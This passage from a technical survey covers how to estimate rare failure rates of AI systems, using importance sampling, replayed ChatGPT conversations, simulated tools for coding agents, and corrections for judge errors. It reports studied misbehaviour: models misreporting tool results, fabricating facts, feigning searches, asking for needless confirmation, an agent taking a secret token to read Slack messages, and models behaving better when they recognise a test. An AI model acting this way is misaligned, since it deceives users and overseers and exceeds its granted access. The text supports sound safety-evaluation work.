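Failures were more common on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8% in the three categories highlighted in the paper. Weighted Ensemble's estimates were closest to the reference in all three. In the two categories with the higher rates, its estimates varied about as much as those from plain sampling would with the same 1,024 replies, so it saved little or no sampling. Both proposal methods gave estimates well below the reference in those two categories, possibly because the proposals missed some failures.

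Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt and reused the old samples. At the lowest threshold, the two proposal methods gave estimates about 60% too low, because they were designed for the stricter definition and rarely produced the newly included stories. The Weighted Ensemble estimates differed from the reference by 1% to 14%. A developer who revises the rules for a judge could therefore rescore an old Weighted Ensemble sample, but might need to replace a specialised proposal.

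To apply either copying method to an agent, the tester has to save and restore the agent's whole environment, as with splitting. That is possible for a sandboxed computer, but not for an email already sent to a real person. Copying also doesn't help when an agent deletes a database without any earlier sign. If the failure is one exact command, the tester can instead use the shortcut that Yang and colleagues used for single tokens, and compute at every step of an ordinary run the probability that the model would issue the command, even if it never does. Most failures can take too many forms for this to work.

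The experiments in all six works concern single replies, and none of the works estimates a failure rate for an agent that acts over many steps. Yang and colleagues introduce their method with examples of agents that delete databases or make irreversible payments, but they tested it on replies of at most 50 tokens.

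## Predicting misbehaviour rates by replaying real conversations

A tester who can't write p as a program can sample from past use instead. Chatbot developers store millions of real conversations, and a random sample of them contains each kind of request about as often as people made it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) used such a sample from OpenAI's records to forecast how often the company's new models would misbehave after release.

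### From old conversations to a forecast

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from the recent traffic of the current model. Keep the conversation up to and including each message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list, and add any that matter.
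4. Fix the judge's instructions for each behaviour and count the replies it flags. The share flagged is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to the new model's real traffic and compare.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to compare the prices of two phones. The replay gives GPT-5.4 the same request, and the judge checks whether GPT-5.4 makes up prices and claims to have looked them up.

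Replaying real conversations is plain Monte Carlo. The target distribution p is over conversations made of an opening from the old model's traffic and a reply from the new model. Since the tester samples from p itself, every importance weight is 1 and the tester doesn't have to compute the probability of a user's message.

The forecast covers a single reply, because the logs don't show how the user would have answered the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

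Simulated users can carry a conversation further, but then the tester must again invent p. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way. Synthetic customers respond to the agent, and a simulator answers its tool calls. Across four versions of one agent, average simulated scores correlated strongly with scores in real use, though four versions is a small sample. The bank uses the simulation to choose which versions to try on customers, so it doesn't need the simulated rates to match the real ones.

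Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which used four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were kinds of deception.

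Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, and a revised set on 20 April, after improving the replay software. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest thing to predict is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts chosen because earlier models had responded badly to them. Both methods covered 13 cases in which a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%).

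Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten and the usual test in seven. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecasts, and the simulation got all four right.

The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
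|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate for tool results to within 5%, even though that rate had tripled. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. This behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted, while assuming that its rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of only three.

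That assumption did about as well as the simulation overall. The simulation came closer on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was slightly worse on average on the score that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance. This score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if the forecast were right, and it depends mostly on common behaviours. The simulation did much better on tool results and much worse on fabricated facts. These differences almost cancelled out, and a worse score on calculator hacking left the simulation slightly behind. However, the simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

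Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the GPT-5.2 rates. The typical error is a better measure of accuracy, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

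### Changed traffic or an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two errors after the release by also replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4. Let r(5.4→5.2) be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers openings from its own. Then

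forecast / real rate = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / real rate]

The first factor compares two replays by the same model under the same conditions, so it isolates the effect of the change in traffic. The second compares a replay with real use on the same kind of traffic, so it isolates the effect of the replay's faults. The two effects can partly cancel. For example, if the change in traffic doubles the forecast and the replay's faults lower it by a quarter, the forecast is only 50% too high.

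The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must have made that behaviour look at least eight times rarer than it was. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They say they have since fixed this.

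The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging, but the evidence covers only successive models in one series, which people use in similar ways. A model with a new ability, such as access to a user's bank account, would receive requests that the old logs don't contain. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks with the same model than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives the model, may explain some of this weekly variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that testers should probably replay the most recent traffic.

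OpenAI now also compares one simulation with another. In its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, answer the same kind of conversation openings. The ratio of their rates is still correct if the replay makes a behaviour look half as common as it is in both models, but it is wrong if the fault affects only one, as it might if only the new model responds badly to a broken tool. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

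When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own traffic with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software too much. The GPT-5.4 study is therefore still the only detailed blind test of the method.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files, and those files may since have changed or been deleted. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

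Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could use four sources to produce a realistic response:

- the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result, including any network failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can execute commands
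- a database of tool calls and responses from other runs
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without these sources, the judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows only that one judge couldn't tell them apart, but when GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to those in real use.

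OpenAI later used this method in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continuing the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The judge looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the relative reduction from Sol to Astra is about 30% to 69%.

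### How often models suspected a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so Williams and colleagues also measured how test-like the replays seemed. They gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations. The conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

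*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also measured how often the models' written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test. This happened in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. For this and the other measures, the rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. According to a reply under the paper's forum version, models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which also happens in real use.

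The coding simulations look less natural. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its simulated runs and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mixture of models. The judge picked Astra's simulated run over the real one 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

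### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have access to a company's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 behaviours in the new replies with the rates in ChatGPT.

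The forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report an average error factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This accuracy is enough for a rough audit but not for detecting a modest improvement.

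Sheahan and Carroll also hid the models' reasoning from the judge, since outsiders usually can't see it. The average error on misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for replies that conceal uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat conversations are a poor basis for predicting how agents behave. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll selected six behaviours most closely connected with agentic work, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to have finished a task. They report forecast errors about 37 times larger on these six than on the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6, which covers eight behaviours, including these six. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for random error in small counts.

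### The floor set by plain sampling

OpenAI states that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit follows from the sample size, which was about 200,000 conversations for each of the earlier models. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and not at all in 37% of such samples. Estimating its rate to a relative error of 10% would take 20 million replays.

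Discovering an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more occurrences than counting a known one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. They found no new behaviours, which on those assumptions ruled out, at 95% confidence, any that were more common than about one in 35,000 replies.

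### Oversampling the risky conversations

Importance weights could lower this floor. Suppose a classifier divides the logged openings into two groups (statisticians call them strata). Risky openings, such as those that mention weapons or give an agent administrator rights, make up 1% of traffic, and the new model fails on one in 10,000 of them. On the other 99% it fails once in 100 million. The overall failure rate is

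μ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.01×10⁻⁶

or about one in a million. A plain sample of 200,000 replays contains 0.2 failures on average and usually none.

The tester now draws 100,000 openings from each group. An opening's importance weight is its group's share of real traffic divided by that group's share of the sample.

| | Risky openings | Other openings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic (p) | 1% | 99% |
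| Share of sample (q) | 50% | 50% |
| Importance weight | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Expected failures in 100,000 replays | 10 | 0.001 |

With ten failures among the risky openings and none elsewhere, the estimate is 10 × 0.02 / 200,000 = 10⁻⁶. The variance is

(0.01² × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99² × 10⁻⁸) / 100,000 ≈ 1.98×10⁻¹³

which gives a relative error of 44%. Plain sampling would need 5.1 million replays for the same precision, about 25 times as many. An even split is also almost exactly the best one for these rates.

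The two groups contribute almost equally to the variance, although the ordinary openings produce only 1% of the failures. In one test out of 1,000, an ordinary opening fails, and that single failure, with its weight of 1.98, raises the estimate to about 11 times the true rate. The ordinary group also limits what the test can rule out, because by the rule of three, 100,000 clean replays show only that the group's failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, about 30 times the overall rate the tester is trying to measure.

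The method requires the tester to know each group's share of traffic and to give every opening some chance of selection. Measuring the shares takes little compute because the classifier only has to read the openings. Classifying ten million of them would determine a share of 1% to within about 0.3% of its value. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, since the weights depend only on how often the tester selects each group. If it puts dangerous openings in the ordinary group, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

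Failures must also be concentrated in openings that the classifier can recognise. If they are spread more widely, the developer could oversample bad replies as well, using a less safe version of the model as Angell and colleagues do for fixed prompts, and multiply the opening weight by the reply weight. A failure on a risky opening with a weight of 0.02, in which the reply has a weight of 0.005, would count as 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 of a failure. Oversampling would not correct a faulty replay like the one that made calculator hacking look too rare.

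No one appears to have published a weighted replay of this kind. Williams and colleagues mention stratified sampling with a correction only as future work. The closest published work is *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which estimates the share of posts on an online platform that violate policy. A risk score sets each post's chance of being sampled, a language model labels the sampled posts, and weights keep the estimate unbiased. But this method measures posts that users have already seen, whereas a replay has to predict the replies of a model that nobody has used yet.

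Xun and colleagues suggest replacing logged prompts with ones written by a language model trained to imitate users. In that case, p would cover both that model's messages and the new model's replies. A tester could then compute importance weights from both models' token probabilities, but would still need logs to check the resulting rate against real users.

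## Errors that importance weights cannot correct

Importance weights correct for sampling from q instead of p. They give an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would flag simulated runs if situations were drawn from p. As Vin and colleagues put it, guarantees from simulation concern a system's behaviour given a specific model of its environment. The rate in real use can be very different if p, the simulator or the judge is wrong, or if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Running more tests doesn't reduce any of these errors.

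### When p doesn't match real use

Let p_real be the distribution of situations in actual use and μ_real the failure rate under it. The total variation distance between p and p_real is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Failure is such an event, so

|μ_real − μ| ≤ TV(p, p_real)

This is useless for rare failures. A distance of 0.01 means p is nearly right, but 0.01 is a thousand times a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

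A limit on the ratio of the two densities is more useful. If no situation is more than twice as likely in real use as under p, the true failure rate is at most twice μ. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, prove a sharper bound that needs only an average of the ratio:

μ_real ≤ μ^(1−1/k) · (E_p[(p_real(x)/p(x))^k])^(1/k), for any k > 1

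In the braking example, strength follows a standard normal distribution and the car fails when it exceeds 4, so μ is 3.17×10⁻⁵. Suppose the mean strength in real traffic is 0.1 instead of 0. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.04, more than a thousand times μ. With the best k, about 45, the sharper bound is 5.0×10⁻⁵, and the true failure rate is 4.8×10⁻⁵.

The bound weakens quickly when many choices are slightly wrong. Suppose a run has 500 independent, normally distributed choices, about as many random choices as in the highway tests of O'Kelly and colleagues, and each mean is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. For a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ under p, the bound is about 4%.

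### Trying other assumptions on stored runs

A tester rarely knows p_real well enough to compute such bounds, but can find out how much the result depends on p. If p′ is an alternative target distribution, each stored run only needs a new weight:

μ̂′ = (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ ∈ F] · p′(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Reweighting the 450 braking runs from the proposal centred at 4 gives a failure rate of about 4.8×10⁻⁵ for a mean of 0.1. For a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, it gives about 1.4×10⁻⁴, more than four times the original rate. Both estimates have a relative error of about 10%, and neither requires a new simulation. The method works only for alternatives whose failures the proposal q already produces reasonably often.

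For a small change in a parameter θ, Dupuis and colleagues use the identity that Reichherzer and colleagues applied to language models:

d log μ/dθ = E[d log p_θ(x)/dθ | x ∈ F]

For the mean braking strength, the right-hand side is the average strength among failures, 4.2. Raising the mean by 0.01 therefore raises the failure rate by about 4%. A tester can compute this figure for every parameter from the same set of failures, then collect better data on the parameters that affect the failure rate most.

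### A target distribution that others can check

Two competent testers can get different results for the same system just by testing it on different mixes of situations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while another with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have found this figure by weighting the results for each animal by its share of Germany's cats and dogs.

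Wiesbrock extends the idea to settings with many properties, such as railways with automatic trains. The tester lists what can occur on or near the track, divides each property into classes, and states how often each class occurs. A full table of joint probabilities would be too large to maintain, so the tester describes dependencies in simple terms, for example that high-speed lines tend to have gentler curves. Software then computes a joint distribution with those frequencies and dependencies.

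Other people can compare the frequencies and correlations in this model with field data. They can also reuse old tests by assigning each test to a class and weighting it by the class's share of real use divided by the class's share of the tests. These weights are correct only if the tests in each class are typical of that class. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically.

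Sometimes the right target is several distributions instead of one. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to overlook at most one person in 100 million. If it overlooks one light-skinned person in ten billion and two dark-skinned people in 100 million, and the groups are equally large, its average rate roughly meets the limit, but its rate for dark-skinned people is twice the limit. Measuring each group's rate separately reveals this.

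Matching the frequencies of individual conditions and the correlations between pairs still leaves the probability of rare combinations uncertain. Suppose fog, a person on the track and a dirty camera each occur in 1% of situations, and each pair occurs together in 0.01%. If the three are independent, they coincide once in a million situations. But the same figures would fit if they never coincided, or if they coincided once in 10,000 situations. If a system fails only when all three coincide, its true failure rate could be a hundred times an estimate that assumes independence. Wiesbrock has used a rudimentary model to generate scenes for testing obstacle detection on railways, and names an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system as the next step.

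### Situations nobody wrote down, and users who adapt

Reweighting can't add situations that the program never produces. If they make up a share u of real use,

μ_real = (1−u) · μ_in + u · μ_out

where μ_in and μ_out are the failure rates inside and outside the program's range. If one situation in 1,000 lies outside and the system fails in 1% of those, they add 10⁻⁵ to the failure rate. A tester can estimate u without seeing any failures, by sampling situations from real use and counting those that the program could not have produced. If a sample of 30,000 contains none, u is below 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence. Since the system might fail in all of them, their contribution could still be as high as 10⁻⁴.

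Releasing a system can also change p. Suppose one message in a million contains a jailbreak that works a tenth of the time, which gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁷. If the jailbreak spreads until one message in 10,000 contains it, the rate rises to 10⁻⁵ even though the model hasn't changed. Replaying old conversations doesn't capture this increase. The developer can measure the success rate of each known attack and update its share as traffic changes, but needs fresh samples after release to account for new attacks.

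### When the simulator differs from reality

Let a be the probability that a run that fails in simulation would also fail in reality, and b the probability that a run that passes in simulation would fail in reality. Then

μ_real = a · μ_sim + b · (1 − μ_sim)

If μ_sim is 10⁻⁵, the simulated failures contribute at most 10⁻⁵ to the real rate. If b is 10⁻⁴, it contributes ten times as much, so the estimate depends mainly on how often the simulator misses a failure.

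Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulation with reality on a test track in California. In their Scenic program, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The timing of the pedestrian's movements is random. The car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, measured between their centres, in 2% of 1,294 simulations. The researchers then picked seven cases and staged them with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

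| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but similar to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Failures recurred in 62.5% of the track runs of cases that had failed in simulation, and 93.3% of the runs of simulated-safe cases were safe. In one run, the car's software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car then hit it. In the only unsafe run of a simulated-safe case, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

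This is good evidence that simulation finds dangerous cases, but weak evidence about b. Even if the 15 runs of simulated-safe cases were independent, the exact 95% interval for b would be 0.2% to 32%. The researchers also chose the cases by hand, three of them because they were close to failures. Showing that b is below 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 safe track runs of cases sampled from p. A crew of eight managed roughly 25 runs a day, and at that rate the runs would take more than 30 years.

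If a tester can bound how far simulation and reality diverge, counting every simulated near miss within that margin as a failure gives an upper bound on the real failure rate. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a method for bounding the difference between a model's next state and the average next state of the noisy system it represents. The bound holds for every state and control input with a stated confidence, and sampling the states more densely tightens it. The bound would have to be very tight to help here. When Fremont and colleagues repeated four track runs in simulation, the largest deviations between real and simulated paths were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds. A margin of 5 metres would raise the failure threshold to 7.5 metres, and all seven cases would count as failures.

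Another approach corrects the simulator's average error with a small number of real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, simulate a large random sample of situations and repeat a random part of it with a real robot:

μ̂ = (average simulated result) + (average of real minus simulated result in the paired trials)

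The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the simulator is. In tests on robots that handle objects, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25%. This reduction disappears when failures are rare. If simulation and reality disagree once in 100,000 runs, estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ to a relative error of 10% takes about ten million paired trials, as many as testing without a simulator would take.

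Evidence on b is also scarce because researchers tend to measure other things. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies. Of these, 179 try to reduce the gap, but only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions. They call for shared collections of paired simulated and real runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail.

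### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge flags a real failure with probability s and raises a false alarm on a safe run with probability e. The measured rate is

m = s · μ + e · (1 − μ)

If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, a judge that catches every failure but flags one in a thousand safe runs gives a measured rate of 1.01 × 10⁻³, about a hundred times too high. Missed failures distort the estimate less, since a judge that misses half of them only halves it.

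In principle, the tester can measure s and e and solve for μ. But an error of 10⁻⁶ in e changes the estimate of μ by 10%, and measuring e that precisely would take about a billion labelled safe runs.

Auditing is much cheaper. In ten million plain runs, this judge flags about 10,100, and a person who checks them all finds the 100 real failures. To catch failures that the judge missed, the person also checks a random subsample of the unflagged runs. The correction that Badithela and colleagues use for simulators works here too, with the audit in place of the real trial:

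μ̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · [Jᵢ + (Aᵢ/rᵢ) · (Hᵢ − Jᵢ)]

Here wᵢ is the importance weight, Jᵢ is the judge's verdict (1 for failure), and Hᵢ is the human auditor's verdict. Aᵢ is 1 if the auditor checks the run and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the probability of an audit. If every run has some chance of an audit, Aᵢ/rᵢ averages 1, so the judge's errors cancel on average.

Finding missed failures still takes a lot of auditing. If the person audits 1% of the unflagged runs, about 100,000, and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3×10⁻⁵ on the rate of missed failures, which is still three times the true failure rate. If the judge gives a graded score, auditing more of the runs just below its threshold should help. The auditor's verdict also defines failure, so two auditors who disagree about borderline replies are measuring different events.

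False alarms are harder to notice in a weighted test. A test of 450 runs from the braking proposal centred at 4 contains about 225 safe runs, so it has an 80% chance of producing no false alarms. The estimate is then close to the true rate, even though the average over many tests is more than 30 times too high. The error is more likely to show if the same judge guided the search for a proposal. With a true rate of 10⁻⁵, about 99% of the runs that this judge flags under p are false alarms, so a cross-entropy search may learn to produce false alarms instead of failures. The tester should therefore audit the flagged runs before refitting the proposal.

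### When the system recognises a test

Importance weights correct for differences between testing and real use in how often a situation comes up, but not in how the system responds to it. Let f_test(x) and f_use(x) be the probabilities that the system fails in situation x during a test and in real use. The weighted estimate approaches the average of f_test(x) under p, but the failure rate in use is the average of f_use(x) under p.

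If a model behaves safely whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it does in use,

measured rate = μ · (1 − r_F)

where r_F is the share of would-be failures in which it recognises the test. Its overall recognition rate can be misleading. A model might recognise only 5% of test situations, but if these include 90% of those in which it would fail, the estimate is ten times too low. Dangerous requests may well look more like tests than ordinary ones do.

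Replayed conversations contain few of the clues that let a model recognize conventional tests, though simulated tools can bring some back, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. Recognition rates alone don't measure how much recognizing a test changes the failure rate.

A tester could measure that directly by running the same situations with and without a suspected clue, such as an artificial file name, and comparing the failure rates. A proposal that makes failures common would help, since 200 failures in each group are enough to estimate the ratio of the two rates to within about 10% if the weights are fairly equal. The comparison covers only the clues the tester thought to change. Discarding every run in which a model mentions a test is not a substitute, because p would then depend on the model.

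### Comparing systems with a biased test

Many decisions require only a comparison, such as whether a new version is safer than the old one. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that comparing versions requires different evidence from estimating risk. If a test halves every system's failure rate, the ratio between two systems' rates is still correct. Badithela and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated rankings of robot control programs matched real ones.

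False alarms are a bigger problem because they add the same amount to every rate. If two versions have true rates of 1 and 2 per 100,000 and the judge raises one false alarm per thousand runs, the measured rates are 101 and 102 per 100,000. The order is right, but the difference is much harder to detect. It takes about 81 million plain runs of each version for the gap to reach two standard errors, compared with 1.2 million with a perfect judge.

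If the bias differs between systems, a test can rank them in the wrong order. A classifier that recognises 91% of both cats and dogs scores 91% in the test with 900 cats, below the 94% of the classifier in Wiesbrock's example. With Germany's actual mix of cats and dogs, it scores slightly higher than Wiesbrock's, 91% against 90.7%. Test recognition can have a larger effect. Suppose one model fails twice as often as another in real use, but recognises the test and avoids failing in 90% of the cases where it would otherwise fail. If the other model never recognises the test, the more dangerous model will appear to fail only a fifth as often.

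Large changes in failure rates are easier to track than small ones, as the replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 showed. Williams and colleagues attribute this partly to a fixed bias in their replays, which matters most when the true rate has hardly changed. Testers can allow for bias if they can bound how much it differs between two versions. If that difference could distort the ratio of the measured rates by at most a factor of 1.5, a measured threefold drop means the true rate at least halved, apart from sampling error. But a bound based on earlier versions may not hold if the new one is better at recognising tests.
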